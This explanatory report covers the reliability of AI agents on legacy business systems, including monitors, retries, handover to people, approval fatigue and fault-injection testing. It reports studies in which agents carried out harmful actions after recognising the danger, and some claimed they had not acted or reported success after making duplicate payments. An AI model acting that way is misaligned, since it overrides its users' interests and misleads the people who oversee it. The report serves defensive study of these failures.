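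With n calibration runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% level requires at least 19 runs and a 1% level at least 99. *ConfGuard* (2026) monitors AI agents that predict when machines need maintenance. At a 1% level with only 50 calibration engines, the monitor never raised an alarm, which an owner could easily mistake for a sign that nothing had changed.

The guarantee covers only the false alarm rate, not the share of real problems the check will catch. If the score were a random number, the false alarm rate would still be 5%, but the check would catch only 5% of the real problems. The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With any one set of 99 runs, the actual rate could easily be 3% or 7%.

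The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning the new run could just as well have been any of the calibration runs. Actions within one session resemble each other, so 300 actions from three sessions provide much less evidence than 300 separate runs. *ConfGuard* therefore treats each machine's whole history as one unit. Calibration runs from the middle of the month also don't represent runs at month end.

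A software update breaks exchangeability because the new runs come from a different program. Suppose an update adds a banner to every screen, and each screen now scores higher than all 99 calibration runs. Then p is 1% every time, and every action raises an alarm. If the update makes screens simpler, scores may fall and real problems may stay below the threshold. In either case, the guarantee no longer applies and the owner has to collect new calibration scores. Replacing the model that calculates the scores has the same effect.

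Some changes may do little harm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) used familiar tasks to set thresholds for robots, then applied those thresholds to unfamiliar tasks, where exchangeability holds only approximately. The scores of successful runs remained stable. An owner can't assume that a software update will be equally harmless, but can track how many runs have a p of 5% or less. Normally about 5% do. If that share jumps to 40% overnight, someone has probably changed the software.

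### Ten problems among 10,000 actions

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, and the system is outside its design envelope for ten of them. A check detects 95% of such cases and raises a false alarm on 2% of normal actions. These rates sound good, but the daily result is:

- real problems detected: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 = about 200

Only 4.5% of the alarms are real, so a person would have to investigate about 22 to find one problem. The check is reasonably accurate, but normal actions are so common that a small error rate on them produces most of the alarms. Detectors that look strong overall can fail for this reason. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites tests in which a monitor ranked runs by risk well but did not give useful first alerts when its users required a low false-alarm rate.

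Adding a second check with the same error rates changes the numbers a great deal. The table's figures hold if the two checks make mistakes independently, and if 500 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible and have a proportional share of the problems, which is one every two days.

| When the program raises an alarm | Real problems detected per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
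|---|---|---|---|
| One check fails | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Either of two checks fails | 9.98 | 396 | 2.5% |
| Both checks fail | 9.0 | 4 | 69% |
| Either check fails for irreversible actions, both for all others | 9.1 | 24 | 28% |

Requiring both checks to fail removes nearly all the false alarms, but it would miss a problem with an irreversible action about once every 20 days. The mixed rule in the last row would miss one about every 800 days, and a person could still review its roughly 33 alarms a day.

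If the owner used only one check, and only on irreversible actions, there would be about ten alarms a day to review instead of 209. The share of real ones would still be 4.5%.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the two checks are independent. If both read the same slow screen, they will tend to raise false alarms together. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, there would be 100 a day instead of four. A check that tests an invariant in the database and one that compares screens are more likely to fail for different reasons.

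Problems also tend to come in groups. For example, a locked ledger affects every payment until someone unlocks it. If false alarms are independent, three in a row will happen by chance only about once in twelve days, so such a run is strong evidence of a real problem. But by then the agent has attempted three actions, which is too many if the first one can't be undone.

*GridAnchor* (2026) applies a standard statistical correction for running many tests at once to the claims that AI agents exchange in a power grid. The correction limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Flagging ten actions out of 10,000 while keeping that share to 10% would require all ten to have a p of 0.0001 or less, which is possible only with at least 9,999 calibration runs. The correction also works on a whole batch of results, so it suits a nightly review better than a decision about the next keystroke.

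### How well agents notice problems themselves

A good agent might make many of these checks unnecessary by stopping when something looks wrong. Several studies have tested whether agents do this, though none included the strongest models now available.

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) introduces BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 desktop tasks that an agent ought to question. A third become harmful in context, a third are ambiguous, and a third are contradictory or impossible. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files. In another, the user asks for a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk.

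The study covered nine models and used another model to judge the runs. The judge agreed with people 94% of the time on a sample of 48 runs. The agents set out to pursue the goal regardless in 81% of runs on average, and completed the unwanted action in 41%. Claude Opus 4 set out to do so least often, in 63% of runs. Small models completed fewer of these actions mostly because they were less capable.

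Instructing the agents to pause and reflect before each step reduced the rate from 63% to 21% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84% to 44% for GPT-4.1. But some agents recognised a danger and went ahead anyway. One wrote that a requested setting would let anyone read and change the user's files, recommended a safer setting, and then applied the requested one.

These percentages don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced it. BLIND-ACT also contains no matching tasks that an agent should complete, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

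*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Across 263 pairs, the 17 models averaged 46%. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, scored just over 59%.

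Agents handled 81% of the tasks correctly when they should have acted, but only 59% when they should have held back. They did best when a tool was missing or broken and worst when pieces of evidence conflicted, where they got 28% of pairs correct. That is a serious weakness for legacy work, where the sign of trouble is often a mismatch between a screen and a stored record.

In 74% of the failures where the warning appeared only during the task, the agent had already received it and carried on. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to send $5 million, and only the low balance of the simulated account stopped them. Agents were no more likely to hold back when an action would change records than when the task was only to report information. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, they acted and then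 claimed they had not.

Greater skill at completing tasks didn't reliably bring more restraint. Newer Claude and Gemini models showed more restraint than earlier ones, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models showed less, even though they had become better at acting. An owner therefore can't assume that an upgrade has improved an agent's restraint.

An agent can also ask someone for information it lacks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with several essential facts removed or made unclear. Agents could get each fact by asking a simulated colleague the right question. Four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the facts, but 5% to 39% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask.

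An agent failed a task if it missed even one fact, which explains part of the drop. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four models on these tasks, asked about 61% of the missing facts, while GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14%. Training a smaller model to ask better questions improved its results, and the gains carried over between programming and database work, so this weakness is probably not permanent.

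### Confidence as a warning sign

An agent's own estimate of success may be too optimistic to serve as an alarm. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents how likely programming work was to succeed and compared their estimates with the results on 100 tasks. When reviewing finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77%, compared with an actual rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61%, compared with 27%.

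The estimates were too high, and an owner could not correct them by subtracting a constant amount, because they barely separated good work from bad. Given one success and one failure, the reviewing agents rated the success higher in 51% to 58% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Confidence usually fell during the work, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. When the researchers told the reviewing agents to look for bugs, the estimates became more realistic, although GPT's fell equally for correct and incorrect work.

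Using several models doesn't fully solve the problem, because they can share the same errors. Before the work began, the three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. With the bug-hunting instruction, the models agreed less often, and 38% of the predictions they still shared were right.

Even accurate confidence in each step wouldn't give accurate confidence in the whole task, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time, it completes 61% of its tasks when mistakes are independent, but 99% when they all happen in the same few runs.

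*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) found the same overconfidence in GPT-5.1 on five sets of tasks, with all three methods the agent used to report its confidence. On simulated household tasks, the number of steps alone predicted failure better than the agent's combined confidence, because failing runs tended to be long. Step count worked poorly as a predictor on a set of realistic website tasks. Still, a step counter is simple to add, and an agent that takes 60 steps on a refund that normally takes 20 has probably met something unexpected.

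Matsnev got better results by asking agents separately whether the request was clear and whether the next action was right. A single confidence figure mixes the two. On household tasks, the combined score for seeking clarification when necessary and not otherwise rose by 73% on average across five models. But on shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 still sought clarification on only a tenth of the unclear requests.

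### The agent's judgement against independent checks

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared the two approaches. They wrote 144 scenarios about personnel records and computer servers. In 120 of them, a necessary detail, confirmation or approval was missing, and in the other 24 nothing was missing. Seven models worked through the scenarios with no special instructions, then with written instructions to pause when something was missing, and finally with software that checked each action before it took effect.

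In the table, the first figure is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent or the software held back. The second is the share of safe scenarios that the agent completed.

| Model | No special instructions | Written instructions | External check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
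| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

Written instructions made GPT-4o much safer but almost useless, because it kept asking for approval that the user had already given. The external check performed well with every model.

The comparison favours the external check somewhat, because the researchers designed it around the same three kinds of gap they used in the scenarios. There were only 24 safe scenarios, so each one accounts for about four percentage points. The check also relies on a separate language model to decide whether the user has approved the action, while ordinary code looks for missing fields and confirms the system's state. That model receives the conversation but not the agent's reasoning, so a plausible plan can't influence its decision.

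Despite these reservations, the evidence favours using a separate program to check any condition that someone has written down. Comparing a screen with a database record takes a few lines of code, while agents in the AgentAbstain tests handled conflicting evidence correctly in barely a quarter of pairs. The program must get its own data, because if the agent reads an account balance and passes it on, the program won't catch a misreading.

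Independent checks can't cover conditions that nobody foresaw. A banner that reads LEDGER REBUILD IN PROGRESS might match no rule and barely change the screen's score, yet an agent could understand it immediately. It therefore makes sense to let the agent stop an action when it has doubts, but not override a failed check, however confident it is. Because either the agent or an independent check can then raise an alarm, this rule brings more false alarms, and an owner may want to reserve it for irreversible actions.

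## Stopping, undoing and handing over to people

The simplest response to an alarm is for the agent to stop. This works if the system is in a safe state, meaning that people can leave it as it is without further harm. An agent in the middle of a job may have to take one more step to reach a safe state before it stops.

| When the alarm comes | If the agent simply stops | Step that leads to a safe state |
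|---|---|---|
| A customer's record is open for editing | Nobody else can change the record | Cancel the edit and log out |
| Stock has left one warehouse in the accounts but not reached the other | The goods are missing from both | Finish the transfer or reverse it |
| Half the payments in a batch have gone out | Staff may send the whole batch again | Hold the rest and list those already sent |
| A tank is filling | The tank overflows | Close the inlet valve |

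Taking the extra step also means acting on a system that has just behaved strangely. The owner should therefore decide in advance which steps the agent may take after an alarm, and block all others. If the alarm concerns the step itself, for example because the stock screen has started recording entries twice, the agent should leave the transfer unfinished and call someone at once.

### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

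NATS, which runs air traffic control in UK airspace, processes about 800 flight plans in a busy hour. Its software extracts the UK part of each route for the controllers. At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how the system then failed.

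The software found where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for where it would leave. The airline's original plan did not list the actual exit point, so the software tried points further along the route until it came to DVL, the code for Deauville in France. It matched this to the DVL in the original plan, which was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, and so placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

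The software treated the plan as corrupt, disconnected itself so that no false data could reach the controllers, and went into maintenance mode. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds. The plan complied with international rules, and the software had handled more than 15 million others.

The shutdown worked as its designers intended. Controllers received no false data, and the review found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure. Controllers could keep working from stored data, which covered the next four hours. But that data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed or route, and staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand. NATS estimated that it would have needed to restrict flights after about two hours, no matter how much data it had stored.

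Restrictions began at 11:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, some of them for days, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

Restarting the software did not help. The message system that supplied the flight plans deleted a plan only after the software had confirmed it, and the software shut down before it could confirm this one. The message system also had no way to drop a message that kept failing, so it kept the plan at the front of the queue and sent it again each time the software reconnected.

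NATS told the review that the software could not simply reject the plan because it had no way to determine whether one plan was faulty or many. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, added that later messages update earlier ones, so losing a plan could corrupt the updates to it. The review panel still concluded that the system should have been better able to set such a plan aside. NATS's testing in June 2024 supports this conclusion, as it showed that the original 2018 version of the software would have sent this plan to staff and carried on with the rest.

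When one invoice fails, an agent's owner must decide whether the whole run should stop. Stopping is right if the ledger is corrupt, but unnecessary if only that invoice has a problem. Counting failures helps to tell the two cases apart. The agent could pass a single failed invoice to a person and continue, but stop the run after three failures in a row.

### A payment whose confirmation never arrives

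Suppose the wholesaler's agent releases a payment of £4,200, but the connection times out before the agent receives a reference number. The payment may or may not have gone through. In a blind retry, the agent sends it again without first checking.

A read-back is safer, because the agent searches the list of payments and retries only if this one is missing. The retry could still duplicate the payment if the first request is in progress or the list is out of date.

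A keyed retry avoids this problem. The agent attaches a unique key to the first request and reuses it for any repeat, and the receiving system carries out only one request per key. This makes the payment idempotent. The table shows how many payments the supplier receives.

| Agent's next step | First request failed | First request still in progress | Paid, but not yet on the list | Paid and on the list |
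|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Read-back, then retry if the payment is missing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No retry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it, or if there is proof that the first attempt has ended without any effect and cannot take effect later. An empty search result is not proof. If the agent does not retry, the supplier may never get the money, so the agent has to leave the case open and not mark the invoice as paid.

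Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot prevent duplicate requests. Suppose an agent submits a payment, checks for ten minutes to see whether it went through, and then retries. This works if the first request failed. But if that request was only slow and goes through after eleven minutes, the agent pays twice, because the two cases look identical until it retries. Waiting longer doesn't help, since the first request could be delayed even longer.

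Waiting works if the system has a known time limit. If the bank discards any request it has not processed by 17:00, and its list is never more than five minutes behind, a search at 17:05 will show whether the request went through.

Li also tested nine recent models on simulated services in 25,930 runs. The leading models were told to do everything exactly once. When an action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, they duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56%. Newer models may do better. Liu and colleagues quote rates from Li's study of 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Offering a key on every action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

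The key has to identify the payment and nothing else. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the approximate time. If a program recalculated the key for a late retry, the later time could produce a different key, and the receiving system would process the retry as a new payment. Without the time, two genuine payments of the same amount could share a key, and the second would never go out. The wholesaler could use the invoice number instead, with an instalment number if it pays in parts. The receiving system must also store each key for longer than any retry could take to arrive.

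Conventional software should manage the key, because an agent can choose the wrong one. Luna, one of three GPT-5.6 models in the *RetryBench* tests, used the correct key in all 40 decisions when it saw no other, but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "candidate recovery key". The other two models always chose correctly. The software beneath the agent should not automatically retry actions that have no key. In Li's tests, hidden automatic retries cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

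### Reversing a completed step

If a duplicate payment does go out, the wholesaler cannot delete it. It can make a compensating transaction, a new entry that reverses the effect of a completed one, such as a refund or a credit note. The same method can undo a job with several steps. If an agent reserves stock, charges the customer and then cannot book a courier, it refunds the charge and releases the stock. Li lists several systems that offer agents transactions or compensation, including SagaLLM and Atomix.

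Compensation corrects the accounts, but it can't undo what happened in the meantime. Li counts a refunded duplicate as a duplicate because "a refunded double charge was still charged". The customer may have gone overdrawn before the refund arrived. Some steps can't be reversed. Nobody can unsend an email, and Horizon did not let branches reverse deliveries. Side effects can also remain after a reversal. In the ServiceNow example, taking back User X's extra equipment would not restore X's clearance, because neither workflow raises it.

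Irreversible steps should come last in a job wherever possible. Reversals need the same precautions as any other action. The agent should confirm that the original step took effect before reversing it, and attach an idempotency key so that a retry cannot refund the customer twice. The owner should test reversals under realistic conditions, which RBS had not done before it reversed its scheduler upgrade.

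### Rate limits and circuit breakers

Keys and reversals deal with one action at a time, but an agent can also do damage by sending too many actions. A rate limit caps how many it can send in a given period, which protects old equipment with little spare capacity. A circuit breaker is software that counts errors and cuts off access when they reach a threshold, such as five in a minute. After a pause, it lets one test request through and restores access if the request succeeds. AWS's *Legacy system integration*, a guide for companies that connect agents to old systems, warns that a breaker without such a test can leave access cut off long after the old system has recovered.

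A breaker should test with a harmless request and put the failed item in a separate list for someone to examine. At NATS, every reconnection instead began with the flight plan that had caused the shutdown. On a control network, where even a query can freeze a device, it is safer for a person to restore access.

AWS also advises owners to plan what the agent will do while access is cut off. The agent can use stored copies of reference data and put transactions in a queue. But someone has to check the queue before releasing it, because a clerk may have paid some of the queued invoices by hand.

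A breaker should also cut access when a total, such as the money sent or the number of records changed, passes a limit. One that counted only errors would have missed the failure at Knight Capital, where the unwanted trades went through. A breaker can also reduce an agent's freedom without stopping it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding agent whose actions go through an automated safety check. If the agent makes no progress after the check has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking a person for approval.

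### Adapters, and systems that support none of this

An adapter is a natural place for these measures if every action passes through it. The wholesaler's agent would call a single operation, "pay invoice", and the adapter would check the written conditions, attach the key, send the payment, read back the result and count the errors.

Many old systems accept no keys, offer no reversals and return uninformative errors. An adapter can still reduce the risk in four ways:

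- It records each payment in its own log before sending it, so it can refuse a second request for the same invoice even after a crash.
- It puts the invoice number in a free-text field, such as the payment reference, so that a later search can find the payment.
- It sends one payment at a time. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* warns that without keys, simultaneous retries can still cause duplicates even after a check.
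- If no confirmation arrives, it waits until the system's known time limit has passed, such as the end of the overnight job, and then searches. If the search settles nothing, a person decides.

These measures can't guarantee exactly one payment. In Li's tests, even a policy with information on every request in progress achieved exactly-once results in only 87% of runs, because the network sometimes delivered a request twice and services without keys carried out both copies. The owner therefore has to decide whether a late payment or a duplicate is worse. A late payment usually costs less, so the adapter should hold the payment when in doubt, and someone should compare each day's payments with the bank statement.

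One objection to adapters is that they put new, untested code in front of a system that has been in use for decades. The NATS case gives this objection some weight. The check that would have caught the Paris flight plan disappeared when the manufacturer rewrote the software in 2021. NATS did not know the check had existed until it ran tests ten months after the failure. An adapter that replaces a clerk's screen could also drop a check without anyone noticing.

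Adapters that rely on a language model add their own errors. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents an adapter that sorts tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, so that users can forbid a whole category. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category.

But NATS's own remedy also put new code in front of the old software. Its engineers added filters to the message system to keep similar flight plans from causing another shutdown, and did not need the manufacturer to make the change. A small adapter with fixed rules and few operations is similarly easy to test and correct. The objection is much stronger against a large adapter that reproduces most of the old system's logic.

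### What automation leaves to people

All of these measures leave the hardest cases to a person. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why that person may be badly prepared. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who then stop practising the routine work. Manual skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how the process behaves, because people retain it by applying it and seeing the results. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than the routine work they no longer practise.

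An operator who has only been watching also lacks detailed knowledge of the system's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Watching is also unreliable, because even a highly motivated person cannot closely monitor a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

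The argument about manual skill is weaker for office work, because a payments clerk needs less of it than a plant operator does. The argument about knowledge applies fully, since a clerk who has not handled a month end for three years may no longer remember what a zero on the refund screen means. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, finds that technology has become faster and more reliable but the ironies remain.

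NATS also did not have enough terminals or trained staff to do the software's work by hand, because its manual terminals were there to correct the few plans that the software rejected. It estimated that handling 80% of the normal volume manually would take about 200 more people, and the review panel agreed that the cost was not justified. The panel also understood that the staff who knew the old systems would have retired by 2030, when NATS now plans to introduce a replacement system.

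Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. An office could have a clerk process every twentieth invoice. The owner also has to compare the time a person needs with the time available. Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds, and says people can take over if the process can wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. Handing an alarm to a person is therefore a poor response if the safe state lasts ten minutes and the person needs twenty.

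### People approving agents' actions

Many companies rely on people to approve an agent's actions before it takes them. In Anthropic's data, users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it replaced one request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The Citigroup traders similarly clicked through familiar warnings. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

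Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In Yan's study, which was not promoting a product, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Those who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task.

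Asking people for approval less often may not stop them from approving out-of-scope actions. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance and received 11 requests on average instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. The groups are not strictly comparable, because people's own rules determined which actions they saw. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. Software should therefore not treat a run of approvals as permission to stop asking.

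The content of the approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested better approval requests on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent builds the attachment from the raw invoices. The request looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

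| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the drop from the first row is large. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the ordinary one. An owner can spare that time for only a few actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes sorting actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do. Software blocks the most dangerous actions and allows the safest,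 and people review only those in between.

### What a handover message should contain

A person taking over a job needs more information than someone approving a single step. The message should draw on the system's own records, since agents often report success after creating a duplicate. It should include:

- the task, in the words of the original instruction
- the steps that the system has recorded as complete
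- the step at which the agent stopped, with what it expected and what it found
- anything still uncertain, and when the person will be able to find out
- anything half-finished, such as a locked record, and how long it can safely stay that way
- the available choices, including doing nothing, with the consequence of each and whether it is reversible
- anything the person should not do yet
- links to the records behind each statement

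For the missing payment, the message might read: "I sent the £4,200 payment for invoice 20718 once, at 14:02, and received no confirmation. It was not in the queue at 14:10 but may still go through, so it should not be paid again today. The overnight job will show by 07:00 whether it went out. If it did not, you can release it then, one day late. No records are locked."

The message also has to reach someone who can act on it. At NATS, the engineer who could carry out a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. The team followed its escalation procedure and did not contact the manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes, because its engineers understood how the message system and the flight plan software worked together. The wholesaler should know who understands its month-end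 job that well. If that person is on holiday, the agent should not start payments that nobody else could fix.

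## Testing an agent before it gets access

The wholesaler doesn't yet know whether the agent will stop when it should, but it can find out in five stages. The agent first replays past cases, then works on a replica of the system. Testers next inject faults into the replica to see how the agent responds. After that, the agent runs beside the clerks without permission to change anything, and finally it makes a limited number of live payments. A mistake costs real money only in the last stage, so before seeing any results, the owner should set the standard for reaching it.

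### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the agent receives an old invoice with the records as they stood at the time, and a program compares its decision with the clerk's. Replays require few resources, and the wholesaler can pick the most difficult of its 60,000 past payments, such as those that clerks reversed or suppliers complained about. A tester can also change one detail and run the case again. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating agents in companies, recommends repeating an action after changing its authority, evidence or state. For example, an agent that pays an approved invoice should hold it when the approval is missing.

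The testing program should compare outcomes, regardless of the steps the agent took to reach them. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents with and without disturbances on the screen. Even when both runs succeeded, turning one list of actions into the other took about 0.8 edits per step of the original. A test that required the clerk's exact keystrokes would therefore fail many correct runs.

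A recording of a clerk's session has no reply for a screen the clerk never opened. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) solves part of this problem. The software records the replies that an agent's tools give in a first run and reuses them for matching requests in later runs. If the agent takes a new path, the software sends its requests to the real tools. For payments, those tools would have to belong to a replica of the system.

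The clerk may also have been wrong, so someone who knows the work should look at each disagreement before counting it against the agent.

### Where a replica differs from the real system

The wholesaler can let the agent release a payment on a replica of the system and see what happens. The result applies to the live system only where the replica behaves the same way.

| What differs on the replica | What the test can miss |
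|---|---|
| It lacks a patch or has other settings | Actions that work on one version and fail on the other, like the scheduler back-out at RBS |
| It has little traffic | Slow replies, timeouts and full queues |
| It doesn't run the overnight jobs | Payments that the system accepts by day and rejects or repeats at night |
| Its clock stands still | Month-end locks, expired sessions and bank deadlines |
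| Nobody else is using it | Two people opening the same record |
| Simple stand-ins replace the connected systems | Lost confirmations, because a stand-in always answers promptly |
| Testers invented its records | Decades of odd entries, such as a supplier with two account numbers |

A replica may also pause while the agent thinks, in which case an agent that always acts on outdated screens can pass every test. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) compared agents on an interface that paused while the agent was thinking and on one that kept running. In one task, the agent chose the right place to click on a balloon, but the balloon had moved by the time the click arrived. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that web pages also keep changing while an agent thinks.

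The wholesaler can look for differences between the replica and the live system without using the agent. It feeds a day's real transactions through the replica and compares every field of the two databases the next morning. Any mismatch comes from the replica. However, this check covers only the functions the clerks used that day.

An agent that will operate an industrial plant is usually tested on a simulation of it. A simulated valve sticks only if someone has programmed it to, so the test is weakest on physical faults that nobody expected.

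### Seven faults to inject

Fault injection means creating abnormal conditions on purpose to see how the system or agent responds. The wholesaler could begin with these.

| Fault | How to create it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stale screen | Change the invoice in the database just after the agent receives its screenshot | Read the record again before paying, and notice the change |
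| Pre-filled field | Leave an old amount in the payment field | Clear the field and check the new amount before submitting it |
| Duplicate record | Enter one invoice twice, with a space in the second number | Hold both and ask which is valid |
| Delayed reply | Carry out the payment but hold back the confirmation for ten minutes | Leave the case open and send nothing more |
| Changed menu | Swap the positions of "Release" and "Reject" | Read the labels, or stop because the screen doesn't match its description |
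| Partly saved transaction | Cut the connection after the system stores the payment but before it updates the queue | Report which part the system saved, and leave the repair to a person |
| Month-end lock | Set the clock to the last working day and start the month-end job | Make no payments until the job has finished |

Testers should pair each task that contains a fault with a matching task that doesn't, as *AgentAbstain* does. They should introduce the faults one at a time and then together, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) does with timeouts, rate limits and partial responses. Combinations are worth testing because one cause can disable several safeguards, as the missing market data did at Citigroup in May 2022.

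To compare two agents, the owner also has to test them with the same faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a fixed schedule of faults that every system under test receives. In this design, each step has the same chance of a fault. If that chance is 10%, a 20-step task has an 88% chance of at least one fault, so results on long tasks look worse partly because those tasks contain more faults.

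The adapter needs testing as much as the agent does. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted actions at different moments and kept a separate record of what the receiving system had carried out. In 200 tests that involved a crash or a repeated request, simple software carried out the action more than once in 117. Software with a permanent log, keys and a check after each crash never did. When Xu switched off only the check, there were still no duplicates, but after each of the 100 crashes the software could not establish whether the action had happened. A wholesaler that tested only for duplicates would miss this failure.

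The protection had its own faults. When Xu stopped the software from writing its evidence log, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. With the protection, the software also ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version. The slowdown would hardly matter to a wholesaler that makes about 50 payments a day, but it could matter to a bank.

### What fault-injection studies have found

Wu and colleagues tested seven agents on 207 web and phone tasks with 42 kinds of disturbance, such as pop-ups, late-loading pages and misleading labels. Every agent completed fewer tasks with the disturbances, with relative drops between 14% and 79%. Timing disturbances lowered success the most, by 35%, while changes to the screen's appearance lowered it by 16%. The agents also took more unsafe actions. Claude's computer-use agent avoided them in 98.6% of undisturbed runs but in 78.6% of disturbed ones.

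Two phone agents each completed 40% of the tasks on an undisturbed interface. With disturbances, one completed 26% and the other 9%. That difference is only six of the 35 phone tasks, but a test on the undisturbed interface alone would have missed it.

The measure was also generous for work on a ledger, where the first attempt counts. An agent passed a task if any of three attempts succeeded, so an agent with a 60% chance of success on each attempt would pass 94% of tasks.

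Faults that raise no error are harder for agents to handle than crashes. Mazumder and Lia changed one tool reply at a time in 120 scenarios. The best agent handled 39 of 40 scenarios in which a tool failed openly, but only 29 of 40 in which the reply was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. The weakest handled 13 of those 40. In one scenario the user wanted India's current population, and three of five agents gave the 2011 census figure as current although the tool's reply included the year.

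Retrying raised the weakest agent's success rate with timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten. Nothing Mazumder and Lia tried raised its success rate with out-of-date data above four in ten.

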